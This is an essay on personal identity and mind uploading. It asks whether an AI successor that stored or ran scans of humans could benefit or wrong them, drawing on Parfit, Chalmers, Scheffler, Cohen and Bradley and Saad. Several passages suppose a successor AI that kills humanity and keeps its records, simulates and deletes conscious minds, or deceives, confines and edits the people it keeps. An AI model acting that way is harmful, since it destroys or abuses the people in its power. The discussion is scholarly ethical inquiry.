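The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that "to be something later is to be its closest continuer", in a passage that the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reprints. On this view, the traveller is the man in the cubicle if his body survives, and can be the Replica if it does not. The rule does not specify how to measure closeness, so someone who gave enough weight to having the same body could still deny that any copy was Anna.

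#### What matters in survival

Parfit thought that whether a copy is the same person was the wrong question. He imagined being one of three identical triplets, with a dying body and a healthy brain, while his brothers had healthy bodies and dying brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother. People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so he would survive if only one transplant succeeded. If both succeed, there are two people, who might one day play tennis without recognising each other. He can't be both of them, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure, since his relation to each person is just what it would have been if the other transplant had failed.

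Parfit (1987) answered that he would be neither of them, and that this would hardly matter. He thought we have reason to care about the psychological relation rather than identity. Unlike identity, that relation can hold to two people at once. He applied this even to the man left on Earth with a failing heart, whose prospect he called "about as good as ordinary survival", though few people would be comforted by this. In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Rupert Read (2015) uses *The Prestige*, a novel and film about rival stage magicians, to challenge both the method and the moral of Parfit's story.

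In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent favoured a psychological view of identity and 17 percent a biological one. In the same survey, 38 percent leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31 percent toward the view that the person dies.

### Copying a brain quickly or slowly

Chalmers applies this debate to uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Destructive uploading would slice up the brain to scan it. Gradual uploading would replace the brain piece by piece, much as Moravec's robot surgeon does. Reconstructive uploading would work from records such as scans, videos and letters.

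David Chalmers's argument for doubting that an uploaded copy would be the original person starts with a scan that leaves the original unharmed. There are then two conscious beings, the biological BioDave and the digital DigiDave, and it is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

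In his argument for optimism, electronics replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills him. If Dave survives every month, the fully electronic Dave at the end is still Dave. The process could be sped up to take hours, minutes or seconds, and at the limit it becomes an instant destructive upload.

These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first by saying that Dave survives as both beings, much as in Parfit's division. He thinks a pessimist should answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages are essential, as they may be for a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading on similar grounds, appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later ones.

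Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate before undergoing it. Anna's snapshot is a destructive upload with a delay, so it is the kind he is less sure about. His case for gradual uploading relies mainly on an unbroken stream of consciousness, which Anna does not have. But surgical patients cooled until their brains' electrical activity stops don't have one either, and nobody doubts that they survive. Unlike Anna, they keep the same brain, and the dispute is over whether that matters.

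### A snapshot that nobody runs

A successor could do at least five things with its record of Anna. If we assume her body is gone and emulations are conscious, the accounts lead to roughly these conclusions.

| What the successor does | Psychological continuity, with any reliable cause | Parfit on what matters | Bodily and animal accounts | Closest continuer, if closeness is mainly psychological |
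|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs the snapshot | No later person who could be Anna | Nothing that matters continues | Anna is dead | No later person who could be Anna |
| First runs it after a billion years | Anna survives | About as good as ordinary survival | Anna is dead and has a copy | Anna survives |
| Runs many copies at once | None of them is Anna | Each copy has what matters | Anna is dead and has many copies | None of them is Anna, if they tie |
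| Alters the copy before running it | Depends on how much it changes | A matter of degree | Anna is dead, however small the change | Anna survives if the copy is close enough |
| Builds a reconstruction from traces | Depends on how reliably the traces fix her mind | Depends on how much of her mind it recovers | Anna is dead and has an imitation | Anna survives if it is close enough |

The snapshot that nobody runs is the hardest case, because these accounts compare a person at one time with a person at another, and here there is no later person. Anna has no experiences while she is stored, but she might have some again if someone ran the snapshot.

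A dreamless sleeper has no experiences either, but her living brain still holds her beliefs and plans, and she will wake on her own. A patient in suspended animation is more like Anna, since his brain is cold and inactive and he will never wake unless a surgical team warms him. But the team restarts the brain he already had, while Anna's keeper would have to make something new. After an ordinary death, nobody can restart the brain, and there is no record from which to build another. Anna's body is dead too, but the information from her brain is as safe as the cooled patient's.

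Parfit considered a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. On one view the watch exists all month, and on another it stops existing and later starts again. On both views the owner gets the same watch back. Someone who accepts psychological continuity could likewise say that Anna comes back after storage, without deciding whether she exists while stored.

The chance of revival affects what Anna can hope for, but not whether she is alive now. Suppose a keeper has two equally good snapshots, one of Anna and one of her neighbour, and will run Anna's next year and erase the neighbour's. The two files don't differ today in any way that could make one woman alive and the other dead. Similarly, if a hospital burned down with a cooled patient on the operating table, we would say that he died in the fire, not that he had been dead since his brain went silent.

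Under Greenblatt's rule, a paused upload is dead if nobody ever unpauses it, so we can therefore tell whether it is dead only in hindsight. Suppose that every century a keeper revives one snapshot in 1,000 and loses ten in 1,000. The chance that any given snapshot is eventually revived is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. A snapshot still in storage after a million years has the same chance. So a long wait alone does not make Anna dead. Her last chance of revival ends when the keeper loses the file, which nobody feels.

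If the keeper never runs her, it makes little difference to Anna what we call her. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit discusses people whose brain damage has left them permanently unconscious while their hearts still beat. We may call them alive, but he argues that their being alive just consists in facts such as the beating heart, and can't matter if those facts don't. Mark Johnston objected that such facts could matter because together they make up being alive, which does matter. Even if Johnston is right about hearts, it is hard to see what Anna would gain from existing only as an unread file, so permanent storage is as bad for her as death. The joke in *AI 2027* that "arguably" only a few people died is, at best, true only if someone eventually runs the scans.

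### Copies run late, in large numbers or altered

In his argument with Greenblatt about selling records of people to aliens, Soares said the traditional concept of death gets "dodgy" in such cases. He asked what to say if the aliens bought several copies of you, waited billions of years to run you, or distorted your mind before restoring it.

The delay is the least troubling of these. No account sets a limit on how long a gap may last, so if Anna can survive a night in storage, she can survive a billion years. Chalmers compares reactivating a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain could accept that Anna survives the delay if the keeper restarts her original tissue, but not if the keeper builds a new brain from the scan, even the next morning.

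#### Many copies

Selling Anna several times raises another problem if identity is psychological continuity that has not branched. Parfit imagined a Replica on Mars and another made later on Io, a moon of Jupiter. On this view, the traveller survives on Mars until scientists on Io make the second Replica. He then stops existing, though nobody on Mars notices any change. Similarly, if two alien buyers live a million light years apart, making Anna in one zoo could end her existence in the other, where no signal of the event could arrive for a million years.

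Williams thought this absurd. He held that whether a future person is you must depend only on the relation between the two of you. On his view, two Replicas could not both be the traveller, so neither is, and a single Replica wouldn't be him either. Nozick's account has the same problem when two candidates tie. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* objects that it lets factors we would ordinarily consider irrelevant decide whether someone survives. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, replies that the account addresses a problem that no theory can solve if it considers only the relation between the earlier and later person.

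Parfit's view handles these cases best. Anna's relation to the copy in one zoo is the same whatever happens in the other, so a second sale changes only whether either copy can be called "Anna". But his view also allows her to have what matters in survival in a thousand places at once, some much worse than others, and one happy copy would not cancel what happened to the rest.

#### Altered copies

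Parfit also imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a new liking for acting. If they replace them all, he is gone, and the person who wakes up is a copy of Garbo. Yet it is hard to believe that replacing one more cell could determine whether he survives. He concluded that in the middle of the range there is no answer to whether the person is him, and that someone who knew exactly which cells had changed would already know everything about what had happened.

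Erasing Anna's memory of being killed would be one of the safer edits a keeper could make, but many small edits could add up to a much larger change. Suppose the keeper makes ten edits, runs her for a day after each, and each time keeps a random 60 percent of the remaining connections to the original Anna. Every step stays above the threshold of one half, so the chain is unbroken and the result still counts as Anna. But only about 0.6 percent of the original connections are left (0.6 to the power of ten). Parfit thought direct connections mattered more than long chains of them, and by that standard very little of Anna has survived. Soares had warned Christiano of much the same danger.

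#### Reconstructions

Chalmers thinks that anyone who accepts uploading from a scan could plausibly take the same attitude to a reconstruction from videos and letters, if it was accurate enough. On the optimistic view, rebuilding Einstein from records would be like waking him from a long coma. But one of Parfit's examples suggests a difference between the two cases. Just before a climber falls and is knocked out, his companion shouts something, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His belief is true, but it isn't a memory, because it comes from what he was told.

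Everything a reconstruction "remembers" would be second-hand or a guess. If Turchin's random numbers happened to produce the real John Smith's mind, the match would be luck. Only someone who accepts any cause of the match, including luck, could say that John had come back. In a scan, by contrast, each detail is caused by the corresponding detail in the brain.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

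Experiments could show whether an emulation built from neurons and synapses behaves like the original, and which further details it needs. Experiments could even have supported belief in souls. In an example Parfit describes, surgeons replace more and more of a person's brain with dissimilar cells. If something other than the brain carried the mind, they might have found that the person's character stayed the same until, at some critical point, it vanished completely. Parfit thought the available evidence suggested that the brain does carry the mind.

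Consciousness is harder to test, though there is a fact to be found. Parfit argues that if an unfamiliar creature wriggles after an injury, whether it is in great pain can't be just a question of words. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced that consciousness survives once friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and behave as they always did. They may well be right, but this behaviour doesn't settle the question. Someone with a half-electronic brain would report normal experiences whether or not they had any, because the circuits copy the neurons that produce such reports.

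No experiment of this kind could settle whether a conscious, accurate copy is Anna, and asking the copy would not help. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for later revival, quotes a respondent who observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. By the same logic, a faithful emulation of a sceptic would believe that the original had died.

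The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that our words have any definite meaning in circumstances so far from those we developed them for. Parfit replied that imaginary cases can reveal what we believe, though not what is true. If Parfit is right about identity, someone who knew every physical and mental fact about Anna and her copy would have nothing left to discover. They could only decide what to call the copy and how much to care about it.

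People who have their brains preserved need to decide in advance whether an emulation would be them because, as Chalmers points out, they can leave instructions about what to do with their brains. Someone who thinks they can survive only in their original brain can ask never to be run as software. For someone who would accept an emulation, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* raises the worry that their mind might run on a system controlled by someone who does not care about their interests. If the emulation is them, any resulting suffering would be theirs.

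## Whether being kept would be good for the people kept

A snapshot of Anna could suffer if someone ran it, but an archive that only mentions her can't make her suffer. It is unclear whether an archive could do her any good either. Many people hope to be remembered, and some would be glad to think that a successor had kept their letters, but if Anna is dead and nobody will ever revive her, there may be no one left to benefit.

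### Whether anything can benefit the dead

*Posthumous Harm* (Chris Heathwood, 2025) reviews what philosophers have said about whether later events can harm the dead. The main argument that they can starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a living man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but treat him politely to his face, so he never finds out and never feels any worse. Many people would still call this a misfortune for him. If they are right, things can be bad for someone without affecting anything they experience, and the fact that the dead feel nothing doesn't show that they can't be harmed. Joel Feinberg extended this argument to the dead in the 1970s.

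On the standard account, the betrayed man is worse off because he wants loyal friends and doesn't have them. The dead had wants too, so if a man asks for cremation and his family buries him instead, that is bad for him on this account. By the same reasoning, a successor that kept Anna's letters because she had wanted somebody to read them would do her some good.

The obvious reply, adapted from Epicurus, is that the betrayed man exists while his friends laugh at him, but once Anna is dead, there is nobody for anything to be good or bad for. George Pitcher answered in 1984 that posthumous events harm the person who used to be alive. On his view, burning Anna's letters now makes it true that the wish she had last year was going to fail. Critics say this lets the present act on the past. Heathwood disagrees, and compares the case to a woman who says she is smoking her last cigarette. If she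 smokes again in five years, today's cigarette will not have been her last, but smoking again will not have changed the past.

I think this answers the complaint about causation but leaves open how much a dead person's wishes count. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a boy of six who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he no longer wants to at fifty, nobody owes him the ride. The dead no longer want anything, so perhaps their wishes have lapsed in the same way. The boy changed his mind and the dead did not, but we wouldn't put him on the roller coaster even if he had lost his wish through a blow to the head. So an archive may benefit the people in it, though probably not by much.

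All these puzzles assume that people stop existing when they die, so they may not apply to someone preserved as a snapshot. If someone later runs Anna's snapshot and the result is Anna, what happened in the meantime can affect her in the ordinary way. She will wake with her wishes intact and can ask what became of her letters.

A successor that can benefit the dead can also wrong them. Heathwood's list of possible wrongs includes revealing a dead person's secrets, ignoring their will and doing research on them without permission, as the Smithsonian was prepared to do with Ishi's brain. Some philosophers think we can wrong the dead but not harm them. An archive of everyone's medical files and private messages would make it possible for its keeper to wrong billions of people.

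### Whether a successor's memory is the kind people want

Even if being remembered benefits people, being remembered by a machine might not be what they wanted. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks the reader to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects most people would be dismayed, and thinks many would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers work on cures they don't expect to live to see, but they might well stop if they knew everyone else would die soon after them. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

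People also want a place in that future. If friends outlive you, you can imagine the world after your death by imagining that you rejoin them, and the future becomes "more like a party one had to leave early". Scheffler thinks this is part of why people mind being forgotten so much. Those who remember you have to be people who knew you and valued knowing you. A successor with perfect records of Anna would know more about her than her friends did but would still be a stranger. If it had killed her friends, its memory of her would hardly make the future feel less alien.

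Friends die within a few decades, so people also rely on groups and traditions. They hope later generations will share their values, and they see themselves as looking after those values in the meantime. A successor could fulfill this hope. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, adds to Scheffler's account that those who come after us need not be human, as long as they are persons with similar goals and aspirations and don't live in misery.

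*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two possible successors. In one story, robots and cyborgs fill the galaxy with art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life turns everything into paperclips, including the records of human history. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

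The memory bank in *AI 2027* falls between these stories, because its keeper saves the records but continues almost nothing that the people in them cared about. By Scheffler's standard, this is not much better than the asteroid. NYU Law quotes him describing humanity as "an ongoing historical project" against which we judge what matters, and a project that exists only in storage isn't ongoing. A machine that files a cancer researcher's notes after everyone has died preserves proof of her work but can't fulfill its purpose, which was to cure people.

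Scheffler says that he is describing people's attitudes and has not tried to show that those attitudes are rational. He also admits that friends and traditions are substitutes for survival. "Only survival could give us all of what we want," he writes, and he adds that survival is not an option. A successor with good snapshots could make survival possible, at least for people who would accept a copy as themselves.

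### Cherishing a person and cherishing a specimen

What survival would be like depends on why the successor wanted to keep anyone. *Rescuing conservatism*, by the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), defends a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen distinguished valuing a thing for the amount of value it contains from valuing it as "the particular valuable thing that it is", though he did not have machines in mind. Suppose a museum director happily destroys a fine statue because the marble will make a slightly better one. In a passage quoted in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021), Cohen says that anyone who does this has treated the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty.

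Most of the pessimistic arguments about motive concern successors that, like this director, would swap us for anything they found more interesting or pleasing. A successor with Cohen's bias wouldn't, because it would want these particular people, including the dull ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would want that.

But it is possible to cherish a particular thing without caring about its welfare. A butterfly collector may refuse to exchange a favourite specimen, dead and pinned, for a finer one. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that historical significance explains many of Cohen's cases. A successor could cherish Anna for the same reason, as an original human from the decade when people built the first superintelligence. It would carefully protect her from being lost, and might also prevent her from learning, ageing or changing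 her opinions.

The collector lacks the reason Nebel proposes for preserving things. Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake "when and because its preservation is good for it". He applies this to ecosystems and sculptures as well, which is debatable, but it fits people well. A keeper with this motive wouldn't replace Anna, because a better person elsewhere does her no good. It would let her change if the change was good for her and stop keeping her if being kept became bad for her, whereas the collector would keep her as she is in both cases.

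Nebel's reason also outlasts affection. On Scheffler's view, as Nebel describes it, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value, which usually means things we have become attached to. A successor might be attached to the people it knew in its first century and feel nothing for them after ten thousand years. Anna could then no longer rely on its attachment, although being alive might be just as good for her as before.

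### What a keeper could do to the people it runs

Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI could do to minds inside its own computations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes an AI that wants to understand human psychology, simulates many people in enough detail for them to be conscious, and deletes them once it has its results. The AI could do this without being cruel, and nobody outside the computer could see or hear the people inside. Curiosity is therefore a risky motive for keeping people, though it is one of the more plausible ones.

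*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To check that she is safe, OpenMind lets her believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, then erases her memory and tries again. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see whether she stays loyal. When it discovers that she does office work best if she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, it gives her that belief for many such tasks. One stage of testing takes less than two calendar years, during which Emma experiences about ten million years.

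Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind wrongs her in the story: creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, making her work without pay, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. They warn that there may be others, including harms that humans can't experience or imagine. They are writing about companies that make AIs safe for people, but a successor would have all of OpenMind's powers over the humans it ran and no government to answer to.

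Several of these wrongs could also happen to living humans in a reserve. Confinement may be the least of them, since nearly everyone now alive has spent their whole life on one planet without feeling imprisoned. It would be worse for the residents to lose all say over what happened to the planet, or to have a keeper that held back their science in case they became dangerous. Both could happen even in a reserve with excellent hospitals.

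Bradley and Saad doubt that a keeper could make up for such things by making people very happy. In practice, those who profit from mistreating others seldom compensate them, as most livestock farming shows. Compensation also doesn't cancel a wrong. You can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. And the happiness has to go to the person who was wronged. A keeper that tormented one copy of Anna couldn't make it up to that copy by being generous to another.

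#### Consent and exit

Consent would normally settle many of these issues, but a keeper that can edit minds can get consent from anyone. OpenMind's engineers could make Emma say how happy she was to be filing taxes. Bradley and Saad think consent doesn't count if it results from deception and brainwashing. If they are right, nothing Anna says after the keeper edits her can authorise the edit. She would have to agree beforehand, with a fair idea of what she was agreeing to.

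Leaving is harder for an emulation than for someone with a body. A resident of a reserve can leave by dying, and the keeper can't easily reverse that unless it has also scanned her. If Anna, an emulation, deletes herself, the keeper can restore her from the previous day's backup. The restored Anna won't know that she tried to leave, and the keeper can restore her again each time she does.

Bradley and Saad, however, count destroying a person as a serious wrong, so deletion is not a safe choice either. They accept that OpenMind's best defence for deleting some Emmas might be that its other treatment of them had made continuing to exist worse for them than deletion. But OpenMind can use this defence only by admitting to that treatment. A keeper can therefore wrong Anna by deleting her or by refusing to, depending largely on what she wants.

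#### Copying

OpenMind splits large research problems into parts and makes copies of Emma to solve them, each existing just long enough to report its answer. If a keeper did this with Anna, each copy would remember her childhood, have her plans for next year and stop existing by the evening. Some people might agree to this if they expected to carry on as the original, but each copy would remember expecting that too.

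### Keeping or deleting a snapshot

Suppose that Anna's snapshot is in storage and somebody has to decide whether to erase it. If they do, nothing more can happen to her, which we can count as zero. If they keep it, there is a probability *p* that someone revives her into a good life of value *V*, and a probability *q* that someone misuses her and does harm *L*. If neither happens, the file stays where it is, which is also worth about zero to her. Keeping it is better only if

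*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose keeping the snapshot gives a 5 percent chance of 1,000 good years and a 1 percent chance of misuse that leads to 1,000 miserable ones. The expected result is 50 good years and 10 miserable ones. If a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, it is better to keep the snapshot. Erasing it is better if a miserable year is more than five times as bad as a good year is good, which seems true of torture but not of mild unhappiness.

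People who favour keeping everyone usually say that a small chance of revival is better than none. This argument has considerable merit, because Anna has already lost everything that death takes away, so she is like a dying patient who is offered an unproven treatment. The worst outcomes also require someone to make the effort to run her, and a successor that didn't care about her would leave the file alone. If most successors are indifferent, *q* could be very small.

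But indifference makes *p* small as well. A keeper will give Anna a good life only if it cares about her for her own sake or expects a reward from someone who does. It could misuse her simply because it has a use for her, and it could have many, such as experiments, unpaid work and threats against anyone who would give something up to protect her. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the ways an AI might keep human relics to end unhappily. On this view, anyone who tells Anna that she has nothing to lose is ignoring the chance that she will be kept and treated badly.

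Neither side has good estimates of these probabilities, but only their ratio matters. The first side therefore has to show that revival is more likely than misuse, not just that misuse is unlikely. If the second side describes something horrible, it has to compare the probability of that outcome with the probability of a good life.

#### How copies and time change the result

A kind keeper needs only one copy of Anna, but an experimenter might want 1,000. In the example above, misuse would then take away 10,000 years (1% × 1,000 copies × 1,000 years), against the same benefit of 50 years. Five misused copies are enough to cancel that benefit. A kind keeper could also make many happy copies, and someone who adds up happiness would count them all. But Anna wanted to go on living rather than to have many copies, so the extra ones would probably matter much less to her.

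A bad life could also last longer than a good one. Anna could choose when to end a good life, but the keeper would decide when a bad one ended. If it ran her at 1,000 times human speed for 1,000 calendar years, she would experience a million years of misery. The snapshot would then be worth keeping only if the chance of misuse were below one in 20,000.

A longer time in storage can make being kept bad for a person if the keeper's interest in reviving people fades. If the chances of revival and misuse stay the same in every century, a longer wait raises both in proportion and the answer doesn't change. But suppose the chance of revival is 1 in 100 per century for ten centuries and zero afterwards, while the chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 per century for as long as the file exists. Over the first thousand years, Anna has about a 9.5 percent chance of revival and a 1 percent chance of misuse.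 With 1,000 years at stake either way, her expected gain is 95 years and her expected loss is about 10. If the file then stays in storage until someone misuses it, the total chance of misuse rises to about 90 percent and the expected loss to about 905 years. Keeping Anna's snapshot would therefore be good for her if the keeper erased it after a thousand years, but bad for her if the keeper stored it forever.

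An effective right to leave improves Anna's prospects more than anything else in these examples. If every copy of her can end its own run after one bad year, 1,000 misused copies have only 1,000 bad years in total. At a 1 percent chance of misuse, the expected loss is 10 years, and the snapshot is worth keeping again.

All of this assumes that a copy would be Anna. If it wouldn't, she has no personal stake in what happens to the file. The same calculation would still apply to whoever woke up, a new person with her memories.

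### What people say they want

Psychologists have surveyed people on several of the choices involved, though mostly in situations where humans are still in charge. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body. Participants who knew science fiction well were more approving, while those who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were less approving. The scientist chose to be uploaded, so these judgments may not apply to cases where a machine scans people without asking.

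Masaki Iwasaki's *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2023) surveyed 222 American adults about using AI to imitate someone who has died. When the dead woman in the scenario had agreed to it, 58 percent found it acceptable, compared with 3 percent when she had refused. Asked about themselves, 59 percent did not want to be imitated this way. The sample was small, and imitation by a chatbot offers a person much less than revival would. Still, respondents evidently thought that a dead woman's refusal should count, even though some philosophers argue that no subject remains to be wronged.

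For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction. The researchers also described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Under a quarter of the British public sample chose the second and third, but about three quarters did when told that survivors would go on to build a far better world.

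This fits awkwardly with Scheffler's view, which suggests that people would find the end of humanity especially terrible without prompting. People seem to think first of those who die. If so, few would be much consoled if a successor killed everyone but preserved detailed records of humanity. The answers about a better world suggest that many would care what the successor did next.

### What a benevolent keeper would have to do

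A keeper that wanted to be good to people would ask them before scanning them and would accept a refusal. If it couldn't ask, for instance because someone was already dying, it could scan first and ask later. It should then wake one unedited copy of the person somewhere comfortable, tell her truthfully what had happened, and ask whether she wanted to go on. Someone who would rather have stayed dead would be awake for an hour or so, which seems a small imposition compared with the alternatives. If she had left instructions not to be run, the keeper shouldn't wake her even to ask.

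Anyone who went on living as an emulation would need a way to end her life that also erased her backups. That option would be dangerous if she woke to find her family dead and decided within the first hour that she couldn't bear it. Human doctors would want her to wait. Her keeper could pause her for a period she had agreed to and then ask her again, so she wouldn't experience the wait.

The keeper would make further copies of the person kept only if she agreed, and each copy would have the same right to stop. It would edit her only at her request. Because small edits add up, before she accepted the first one the keeper should also describe the person she would be after a hundred.

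A keeper would also have to protect people from itself. One that is kind now might change its goals, lose a war or have its files stolen, and the snapshots would then be controlled by something that might not be kind. It could reduce this risk by letting people hold the keys to their own files, by dividing the keys among several parties who must all agree before anyone runs a stored person, and by setting a date after which it would erase anyone it had not revived. A collector would not want to erase anyone, so a keeper's willingness to do so may be a stored person's best evidence that it was keeping her for her own sake.

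A keeper that cared about the living humans in a reserve would have to tell them they were in one and let them govern it. It would also have to let them leave, whether by travelling elsewhere, becoming emulations or enhancing themselves until they were no longer recognisably human. Given enough time, all of them might do so. Such a keeper would have to let even the last few go, leaving no humans to keep, whereas one that valued humanity as a specimen would stop them.
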